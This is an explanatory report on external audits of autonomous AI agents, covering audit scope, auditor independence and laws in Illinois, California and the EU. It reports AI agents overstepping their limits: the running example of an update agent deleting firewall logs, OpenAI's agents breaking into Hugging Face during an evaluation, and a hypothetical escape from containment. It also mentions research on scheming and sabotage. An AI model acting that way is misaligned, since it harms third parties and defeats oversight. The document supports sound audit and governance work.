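# External audits of autonomous AI systems: what auditors examine and when regulators should be notified

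## What an external audit of an autonomous AI system is

In an external audit of an autonomous AI system, a party outside the company that runs the system's AI agents examines the agents, the software and permissions around them, and the company itself. The auditor works against stated criteria (a law, a technical standard, the company's own safety policy), sees information that the public does not, and reports a conclusion. The company under audit is usually the developer, the firm that trains or runs the system. A different firm that puts the system to use is the deployer. The practice is new, and much of the outside scrutiny that AI developers accept today meets only part of this definition.

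### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code, using accounts or browsing the web, over many steps without a person approving each one. There is no consensus definition of an agent, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for technology and media. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, applies a working threshold that requires a system to handle most tasks independently but allows it to depend on a person for critical decisions.

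A simple job shows the parts. Suppose a company wants an agent to keep the software on its computers up to date, and an employee in the IT department types a request to install this month's security patch on every machine. The software-updating case appears in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

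The request goes to the model, usually a large language model (LLM), together with standing instructions that describe the agent's role and limits. The model writes a plan to list the machines, find the ones without the patch, install it, restart them and check the result. On its own the model can only produce text, so for each step it writes a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software turns into a command. The company's network then checks whether the agent's account has permission to run that command. Some commands may also need a person's approval or be blocked by a guardrail, a filter that stops actions against policy. If the command runs, the model receives the result as text, for example that twelve machines had no disk space, and picks the next step. Memory carries facts from one step or session to the next.

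A logging system records an agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls, messages and results in time order. This record is called a trace, and much of an auditor's work is reading traces. IMDA added controls and logging to its list of an agent's core components only in the May 2026 version.

In the agencies' scenario, the company has given the update agent broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply the patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The model does not malfunction. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. A more cautious model might have refused, but narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion whatever the model did. This is why the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners hold that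 an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

IMDA draws a related distinction between an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) and its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps, and how often a person must approve them). A coding agent that can list files but needs approval to open one is low on both, while one that browses the web, writes code and deploys it without approval is high on both. The update agent had a very wide action-space for a narrow job.

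Companies often split such a job among several agents. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that share tasks, messages or resources, so that one agent's output affects what another does. For example, one agent might find the unpatched machines and pass the list to a second, which installs the patch before a third checks the work. IMDA calls this pattern sequential and describes two others, one in which a supervising agent directs specialists and one in which a "swarm" of agents works at the same time and passes tasks around. Splitting the work lets the company give each agent narrower permissions. But one agent's mistake becomes another's input, and IMDA warns that the group can behave in ways that nobody could predict from testing each agent alone.

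### How it differs from auditing a chatbot or a set of accounts

Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, describe a hypothetical audit of an insurer that sets its premiums with AI. The auditor submits a batch of test applications, finds that customers in certain parts of town get higher quotes, and uses access to the insurer's systems to trace the difference to out-of-date accident data. The method suits a system that takes in an application and returns a price. It mostly suits a chatbot too, since a chatbot returns text and little else happens until a person acts on it. Financial audits are easier in one respect, because last year's transactions stay the same however often anyone checks them.

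An agent acts on other systems during a test, so the test itself can do damage. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

Agents also vary from run to run. The six cyber agencies note that identical prompts can lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random, the text it has in view differs, and the environment changes. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) adds failing tools to the list, notes that small errors compound over long tasks, and presents evaluation from traces as a response. An auditor who runs the update job once and finds every machine patched has learned little. The firewall logs may have disappeared during the run, which checking only the patches would miss, and the next run may go differently. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators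 test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from model to system to many agents adds more sources of variance.

The records are also less safe than a ledger. The update agent could delete logs because it had write access to them. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker uses a purchasing agent's trusted identity to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate. Staff can falsify accounts too, but an agent might destroy records without anyone intending it, for example when told to free up disk space. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and an auditor would want to confirm that isolation before trusting any trace.

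Auditing the model by itself is therefore not enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one component and applying the result to the whole system. Someone who tested only whether the model installs patches correctly would have passed the update agent. Conclusions also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds.

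### Audit and the other kinds of scrutiny

Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a methodical review of an organization by someone qualified to judge it, based on evidence about the organization's activities, records, technology and claims. It is meant to give assurance that the organization's statements are accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both. During the audit, the auditor produces findings. A finding is a conclusion that something departs from the criteria, together with the supporting evidence and a severity grade. For the update agent, one finding might be that it had write access to the firewall logs, which it did not need for patching.

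Several other kinds of scrutiny could look at the same deleted logs, and people often call all of them audits.

| Kind of scrutiny | Who does it | What they would ask about the deleted logs | Who gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer's own testers or outside ones | How often does the agent delete logs when a request tells it to? | Whoever arranged the test, and sometimes the public |
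| Internal audit | A function that reports to the company's board | Did our access controls work, and did anyone review the agent's permissions? | The board |
| Certification | A body that certifies against a fixed standard | Does the company manage access in the way the standard requires? | Customers, who see the certificate |
| Incident investigation | The company, or outsiders it lets in | What happened, in what order, and why? | The company, those harmed, sometimes the public |
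| Government inspection | Officials with legal powers | Did the company break the law? | The authority, which may order changes or impose penalties |
| External audit | An outside party with access to non-public information | Do the permissions, the logging and the company's oversight meet the criteria, and are its claims about them true? | The board, others in a shorter version, in some cases a regulator |

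An evaluation here means a test of what a model or agent can do or tends to do, and it is one kind of evidence used in an audit. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organizations behind them.) Suppose testers find that the update agent deletes the logs in 30 runs out of 100. That result is useful, but it doesn't explain why somebody outside the IT group could give the agent orders.

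Internal audit is the easiest to confuse with external audit, because outsiders may do the work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a management function that reports directly to the board, and notes that a company can outsource it entirely. An outsourced audit is still internal because its purpose is to inform the company's own board. The paper sorts possible audit subjects into three levels, which work equally well for external audits. For the update agent, a model-level review would test whether the model recognizes a request it should refuse. A system-level review would examine access controls and logging, and a governance-level review would examine who approved a launch with such broad permissions. Gomez and colleagues judge that model-level results go out of date fastest and governance-level results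 slowest.

A security certification may cover less than its name suggests. AI developers obtain security certifications such as ISO, from the international standards body, and SOC 2, a scheme for reviewing a service provider's controls. A company could hold both when its agent deleted the logs, if the standards did not cover what an agent's account may delete.

The terms for outside auditors vary between papers. Farley and Lansang treat "third-party" and "external" auditors as separate categories, whereas Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for assessments by outsiders generally. A reader who sees either term in a company's announcement should check what access the outsiders had and what they reported.

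### The organizations that do the work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. Historically, it has measured what agents can do on a computer. More recently, it has also examined whether agents take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. In August 2026, it published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access that they provide. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free access and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

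Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues objectives that conflict with its developers' aims. Its *Scheming research* lists, for example, a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission written into its legal form, and said that a separate team would build products for monitoring agents (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo also argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It concludes that developers need embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access. Apollo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but this does not weaken its point about timing.

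Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that mainly builds tools for others to use in oversight. Its *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* describes systems for monitoring agents, testing their behaviour and interpreting models' internals, and reports that developers and governments have used them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, before release. Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety issues that developers fixed before launch. AISI also helps fund METR, so the evaluators are not all independent of one another.

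These organizations have mostly published evaluations. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered company-wide governance or organizational controls. A month later, Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR's incident investigation and its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report came after both papers, so the gap may have narrowed somewhat.

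### What the auditor concludes and who must be told

The Hugging Face break-in and other incidents of mid-2026 drew legislators' attention to this work. On 29 September, six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. The next day, METR posted its president Chris Painter's written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face incident and the wider pattern of risks from agents.

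A legislator who wants audits has to decide what the auditor should reach a conclusion about and who must be told. An audit finding and a duty to report can each arise without the other. An auditor might grade the update agent's write access as a serious finding although nobody had ever misused it, and a law that covers only actual harm would not require the developer to report it. Or the agent might delete the logs during a real attack, and the legal deadline for reporting might pass before any auditor had started work.

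Notification means telling a regulator about an event or finding within a set time. It is separate from publishing a report, which has a different audience. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, a shortened version to outsiders, and the full text to regulators only in some cases. A serious finding could then stay inside the company unless a law required its disclosure or the auditor chose to disclose it.

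## Appointing an auditor: legal duties and independence

Few AI developers are legally required to hire an external auditor. Illinois has passed the first American state law requiring annual outside audits of companies that build frontier models, starting in 2028. California has written rules about who may audit, but it doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. The other American measures are bills, recommendations and promises. In Europe, a voluntary code commits its signatories to outside testing, which is only one part of an audit.

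| Measure | Status | Who must have an audit or evaluation | Who may do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start on 1 January 2028 | The largest frontier developers, every year | An independent third party |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code, linked to the binding AI Act | Signatories, for their highest-risk models, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators |
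| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Nobody | Auditors on the state's register |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Nobody | Auditors may apply for a state designation |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | Bill | Developers it covers, every four months, if it passes | Independent evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill | Nobody unless Congress passes it | Open until then |
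| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Proposal | Major developers, if the legislature agrees | Verifiers with a state licence |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary pledge | Nobody by law; six companies made the promise | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Embedded-evaluator commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary pledge | Nobody by law | Outsiders whom the company admits |

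### The duty to have an audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the act defines a frontier developer as a company that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. Probably only a few companies meet both tests today.

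Each of these companies has to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The auditor checks whether the company complied with its framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new agent for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to hold back any agent that scores above a certain threshold. The auditor would check that the company ran the tests and kept to the threshold. But if the company set the threshold too high, it could pass the audit and still release a dangerous agent. The act lists topics that a framework must cover, but the company still decides much of what it says about them.

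The Massachusetts bill would address part of this gap. According to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, it would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic has backed the bill, while OpenAI has backed a narrower version. Testing three times a year suits AI agents, which change often. But tests of a model do not show whether the company follows its own procedures, so the Illinois and Massachusetts approaches would work better together than alone.

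TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the Illinois audit requirement because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, as Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits. Legislators kept the requirement, clarified what qualifications auditors need, and delayed its start from 2027 to 2028. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $3 million.

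TechNet has a point about standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which is broadly sympathetic to outside assessment, accepts that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to measure. This is less of a problem for an auditor checking whether a company did what it promised, but it becomes serious when the promise depends on a measurement, such as a threshold for cyberattack ability. An accounting firm could confirm that the test happened but would probably need specialists to judge its quality.

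California nearly adopted a similar duty before Illinois did. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, originally required independent audits from 2030. According to California Assembly staff, legislators removed the requirement, along with other provisions, to answer the bill's opponents. Under the final law, companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and government bodies check their claims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this design as a way to collect evidence before anyone sets detailed rules for a fast-moving technology. But it leaves the checking to the state, which may lack the staff or the access to examine an agent closely.

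In the European Union, the AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, in addition to their own testing. The code makes exceptions, such as when a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or when the developer searches for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators. An outside evaluation of a model also need not cover the permissions, logging or company decisions that made the update agent in the earlier example dangerous.

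No federal law in the United States requires audits of this kind. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the House of Representatives, and the White House accord is only a promise. The accord allows an evaluator in place of an auditor, so a company could arguably keep its promise by commissioning tests of one model.

### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets rules for everyone who carries out a "covered AI audit", the term both laws use for an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer has the safety procedures that SB 53 requires would probably count, but a measurement of how well a model writes code, unconnected to any legal requirement, probably would not. Much of the work that METR and similar organizations do might therefore fall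 outside the rules.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered audit in California without registering, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Applicants must describe their services and qualifications, list the California laws they audit against, and provide an operating procedure that refers to recognized standards. They must tell the state within 90 days if important details change, and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. AB 1405 also specifies what audit reports must include.

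Newsom brought forward the start date of the register in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September. The state's Government Operations Agency now has until 1 December 2027 to set up the register and begin using it. Auditors will therefore have about 13 months to register before the ban on unregistered audits begins. The deadline of 1 May 2027, which some summaries also apply to the register, is for publishing the criteria for the special designation under SB 813.

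AB 1405's independence rules deal with three situations:

- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work. A firm that designed the update agent's logging system could not later audit the logs, because it would have to report its own mistakes.
- An auditor may not assign a person who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

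The third rule is narrow. If an engineer who set the update agent's permissions left the developer in March 2029 and joined an audit firm, the firm could not assign her to an audit of those permissions until March 2030. But the firm could still take the job, and it could assign her to a part of the developer's business for which she had no responsibility, as long as the general rule about impaired objectivity allowed it. The 12-month bar also applies only to people who move from the developer to the auditor. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year has an incentive to be lenient, and only the general rule would cover that conflict.

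The agency can investigate suspected violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules automatically, and the state's accountancy board coordinates enforcement against them. This might help the large accounting firms enter the field quickly, but a license does not show that an accountant understands AI agents.

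SB 813 creates a voluntary second tier of auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency gives this designation to AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the methods for doing so. Applicants submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they remain free from control by the companies they assess. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the law.

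The state also continues to oversee an IVO after designating it. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must consider factors including conflicts of interest, poor documentation, misrepresentations and lapses in cybersecurity. It makes sense to include cybersecurity, since an auditor of agents may hold unreleased models or details of how to break into a system. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. It may redact sensitive material but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

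Neither law obliges a developer to hire an IVO or any other auditor. Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave developers a strong incentive to do so. At one stage, a company whose AI had caused injury or damage could have used a certificate from an approved body as a defence to liability. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant to a case but not as conclusive, so the incentive is much weaker and its strength will depend on the courts.

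California has a register of auditors but doesn't require audits. A developer that must be audited under the Illinois law, which creates no such register, could choose an IVO registered in California. Registration would be some evidence of the IVO's competence, but the Illinois law still leaves the choice of auditor to the developer.

### When the developer chooses and pays

Suppose the developer of the update agent needs an audit before the end of the year and asks two firms for proposals. The first wants six weeks, the raw logs and permission to rerun the agent's jobs. The second offers to read documents and interview staff, finishing in two weeks at half the price. Both firms are honest, and neither has promised a favourable report. The lower price and shorter schedule will tempt the developer to choose the second firm, and if enough developers do so, the first will have to copy its rival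 or leave the market.

SB 813 would not prevent this. It would let an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule would stop the crudest form of bribery, but a developer unhappy with the result could still hire a different IVO the next year.

An auditor that refuses developers' money can still depend on them for the means to do its work. METR, which does not take the companies' money, used about $400,000 in free credits for running AI models in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The credits came from OpenAI, the company under investigation, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used them to run a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This does not show that METR softened its conclusions. However, Rif Saurous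 of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work can continue, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares IVOs with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks packaged loans together and paid the agencies to rate the packages. If an agency employee thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The ratings came to bear little relation to the risks. The agencies had government certification, as IVOs will, but this did not help much. Any penalty for a bad rating was about a decade away and never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, whereas an agency that refused business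 lost market share immediately.

Scholl thinks customers may not correct the problem either. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire inspections because they would suffer in a fire. The buyer of an AI agent may care more about what the agent can do, since much of the possible harm would fall on others. The Hugging Face incident fits this argument quite well. The agents broke into the systems of a company that was not running the test and had no say in how carefully anyone had checked the agents beforehand.

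The comparison with credit ratings is also less exact in other respects. A top rating made a package of loans easy to sell, while an audit under SB 813 brings only a modest legal advantage. Developers therefore have less reason to shop around for a lenient audit, and one that does not want an audit can avoid it altogether. The incentive to seek a lenient audit will be stronger in Illinois, where developers will need a report every year. Those that don't want to learn anything from the report will be drawn to the quickest acceptable one.

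Supporters of licensed verifiers are aware of the danger of leniency. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described one version of the idea in 2023. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has promoted a similar one and sponsored SB 813, according to California Assembly staff. In both versions, the government sets the required level of safety and licenses private organizations to verify it. The verifiers compete to find better methods. A verifier can lose its licence if its clients fall short of the government's standards, so leniency should hurt its business in the long run. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a verifier could also impose meaningful penalties on a developer without dropping it as a client. Scholl notes that Fathom's version lacks this power.

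Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, hopes that independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" from the coercive decisions that governments make with them. Scholl quotes this argument but rejects it, because the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. This objection seems right, but an official deciding whether to restrict an agent would still be better off with a competent outside report than with the developer's account alone.

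The more important disagreement is whether the government could discover a bad verifier in time. If it has to wait for a catastrophe, Scholl's argument is very strong, because catastrophes are rare and a careless verifier could look as good as a careful one for many years. But a regulator could also learn from smaller failures. If an IVO approved a developer's containment measures in June and the developer's agents escaped from a test in July, the agency would have good reason to examine the IVO's work. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the agency would have many such opportunities, provided it heard about them. SB 813 also lets the agency act on poor documentation or a conflict of interest before any harm occurs, which makes the law somewhat stronger, at least on paper, than the scheme Scholl criticizes.

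The law still has a gap because IVO status is optional, and an organization that lost it could stay on the ordinary register and keep selling audits.

### What California's experts propose

In his September executive order, Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency to recommend stronger laws by 16 November. Among other things, he wanted advice on whether large frontier developers should have to place IVOs on site, and whether IVOs should verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file with the state. The agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Hadfield. The report favours licensed verifiers, and Hadfield, who helped to shape its recommendations, has long advocated them.

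The report mainly recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, as described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Checks during training would address Apollo's objection that tests of a finished model come too late. The report also proposes emergency powers to shut down dangerous models and to limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

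UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency, says that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests, carry out continuing assessments, have sufficient access to the models and give their findings to the state. California could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical competence. The report suggests more cautiously that the state should consider assigning auditors to developers itself. All of this would need legislation, which legislators can introduce from 7 December 2026.

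### Comparing the remedies

A revocable licence mainly protects against incompetence and clear misconduct. If the law requires an audit and only licensed organizations may do it, an auditor that loses its licence can no longer do that work. This would close the gap in SB 813. But licence holders would still want to please the developers who choose between them, so licensing alone does little about the two competing proposals for the update agent. The state would also need staff who can tell a good audit of an agent from a bad one, and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

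The threat of revocation is credible only if other auditors can take over the work. Scholl points out that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few of them are left. After the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, its accountants paid a fine of just $745,000. A state with three licensed IVOs and an annual audit requirement would face the same difficulty. If it revoked one license, the other two IVOs might not have time for the extra audits, and developers could reasonably complain that they had no way to obey the law.

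Under state assignment, an official or a random draw would decide which IVO examined which developer. In the example, the six-week firm could no longer lose the job for being thorough. This is the most direct answer to the credit-rating comparison, and reformers also discussed mandatory random assignment for the rating agencies. Scholl objects that assignment would remove the competition that was supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. An IVO that receives the same number of jobs whatever it does has little financial reason to invent a better test.

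That drawback seems tolerable for now, because nonprofits and government bodies that were not competing for audit fees have done much of the existing work on testing agents. A state could also preserve some competition by assigning more work to IVOs whose conclusions proved sound, although it would need a reliable way to judge this. Matching IVOs to audits is a harder practical problem, because an IVO that is good at testing for cyberattack ability might be poor at examining company governance, and a random draw ignores such differences.

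Even if the state appointed an IVO, the developer would still pay it and control its access, and the IVO might still need the developer's free credits to review the material in a large investigation. Pooled funding is meant to address this financial dependence by having developers pay into a common fund, which would pay the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse along these lines. Such a fund could have bought METR's $400,000 of credits at the normal price, so that METR owed nothing to the company it was investigating.

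If developers pay for audits through a pooled fund, someone has to run it. If the largest contributors sit on its board, they could press for a smaller budget or friendlier auditors, and that pressure would be harder to see than in a contract between two companies. If the state runs it, the fund becomes something like a tax, with arguments every year over the rate. And if each developer still chooses its own auditor and sends the bill to the fund, it can keep rewarding lenient auditors with work. Pooled funding therefore works properly only if someone other than the developer assigns the auditor.

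California's report proposes a different levy, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, which would fund CalCompute, a public computing service for AI research. Public computing might eventually reduce auditors' dependence on credits from the companies. But developers would still pay the auditors who examine them, and as long as audits remain voluntary, the surcharge would make developers slightly less likely to buy them.

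Outside auditors usually arrive late and see what the company has prepared for them. Embedded evaluators address this weakness by working inside the developer for months. They can examine an agent while engineers are still building it, notice that someone has widened its permissions, and ask about it the same day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Both commitments remain voluntary, so unless a law prevents it, each company can choose its evaluators, decide what they may see and end the arrangement at any time.

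This access also creates a greater risk of capture, in which people who are supposed to check a company gradually adopt its point of view. This can happen without bribery, because the evaluators eat lunch with the engineers, learn the company's reasons for every compromise and rely on them for daily help. Some will also consider applying for a job there, and AB 1405's 12-month bar does not cover such moves. Shorter postings, outside pay and a manager who works elsewhere would reduce this risk, but frequent rotation would also lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes embedding useful.

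Embedding evaluators can also conflict with the rule against auditing one's own work. Suppose an embedded evaluator notices that the update agent can write to the firewall logs and helps the engineers design narrower permissions. A developer would want this help, but if the same organization audits the agent's permissions at the end of the year, it will be judging a design it helped produce. California could require a different IVO for the annual audit. This would preserve independence but require finding two competent organizations for every developer. Alternatively, the state could let embedded evaluators report their findings but forbid them from suggesting repairs.

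## Setting the scope and the level of assurance

Once a developer has an auditor, they must agree on what the audit will cover and how thoroughly the auditor will check it. Customers and the public mostly want to know whether the system is safe, but that question is unanswerable without specifying which system, which harms, which period and what evidence would count. The auditor therefore replaces it with narrower questions and writes them into a scope statement before the work begins. METR, for example, worked from seven agreed questions in its Hugging Face investigation.

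### Turning a claim into something an auditor can check

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, offers a test of whether anyone can check a claim about an agent. Before reading any records, the auditor must be able to name:

- the policy that the agent should follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, and who writes them
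- the rule for reaching a verdict

The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. An auditor can tell that the claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test without reading any logs.

Zhao gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the attachment before the email goes out. The new claim is narrower. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets one approval cover a batch of documents. A customer who had read only the original statement would probably not have guessed either point.

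The auditor then concludes that the claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable. On 6 March, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address after somebody clicked a confirmation in its chat window, but the server that issues approvals had no record of an approval. If that server's records are complete, this email contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim takes much more work, because the auditor needs evidence that they have seen every relevant email and must find that each one followed the policy. When a necessary record no longer exists, the claim may be undecidable, and the auditor reports which record is missing.

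Under this strict rule, one unapproved newsletter among 50,000 emails would contradict the claim as much as a leaked contract would. Zhao deliberately leaves aside materiality, the accountants' term for how large an error must be before it matters, so an auditor would need to report how many exceptions there were and how serious. Some policies are also hard to check this way. An auditor can't tell from the fields of a log whether an email reveals somebody's identity, because that depends on what the email means.

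### Deciding which layers to include

The auditor also has to choose which parts of the system and the company to examine. The table below divides these into seven layers and illustrates each with the earlier example of the software-updating agent that deleted firewall logs at an insider's request.

| Layer | A question the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Model | In how many of 100 runs does the model refuse a request to delete the logs? |
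| Surrounding software and permissions | Can the agent's account write to the firewall logs? |
| Monitoring and shutdown | In an unannounced drill, do staff notice a deletion and stop the agent within ten minutes? |
| Interaction with other agents | Does the agent delete the logs if another agent passes on the request? |
| Internal use before release | Did employees run the agent on company machines before it had passed its release tests? |
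| Security | Can someone with a stolen employee password change the agent's standing instructions? |
| Company decision-making | Did the manager who approved the write access see the test results first? |

Leaving out a layer saves money but limits what the auditor can conclude. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct result about one part can mislead people about the whole. The first, which they call portfolio blindness, occurs when the auditor examines the company's best-known product while a riskier system runs elsewhere. This is a particular danger with internal tools, which may have broader permissions than anything the company sells. Configuration drift occurs when the company runs a different set of tools, filters and instructions from the one the auditor tested. Components that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses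 a harmful request in a chat may carry it out in small steps as an agent. Finally, a company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems exposed, so that a thief can take the model and run it without the safeguards.

An audit that examines only the company's decision-making can also mislead people. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit bureau that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known software vulnerabilities that it had left unpatched. An auditor who read only the procedures could have given the company a good report.

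Brundage and colleagues would add computing hardware to the seven layers. If a company can't account for how it used its computers, it may have trained a model or run agents that the auditor doesn't know about. They also want auditors to consider four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. An audit of the update agent could reasonably leave out social harms.

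The audit team's skills also limit the audit's scope. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks the expertise to understand. Few audit firms could meet that standard for a frontier developer, but the rest could at least exclude the areas they aren't competent to judge and say so.

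A scope statement can also be too rigid. If the auditor of the update agent discovers mid-audit that a second agent shares its account, the contract should allow the auditor to examine the second agent too. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies can use a narrow scope to technically keep their commitments while leaving serious risks unexamined.

### Where the criteria come from

An auditor needs a standard to judge the company against. The most readily available one is the developer's published safety framework, and the company can hardly complain that its own standard is unfair. But, as under the Illinois law, a company that writes its own criteria can make them easy to meet. Vague promises are also safer for the company than precise ones. If one developer promises to "monitor agents appropriately" and another promises that a person will review every serious alert within an hour, the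 second is far more likely to fail its audit, even if its monitoring is much better. Regular audits could therefore make safety frameworks vaguer unless auditors also judge whether the promises are adequate.

The law fills only part of this gap. Brundage and colleagues note that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require companies to have a policy. In their comparison, California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act cover unintended behaviour only partially, whereas the EU's code of practice covers it fully. Since unintended behaviour is the main concern with autonomous agents, an auditor who relied only on the state laws could miss a good deal.

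Technical standards for agents are still at an early stage. Zhao examined several drafts from September 2026. One, from the American standards agency NIST, covers the documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. A draft on authorizing agents from the internet standards body IETF leaves each company to write the policy its agents must follow. Neither would give an auditor a complete set of criteria for the update agent.

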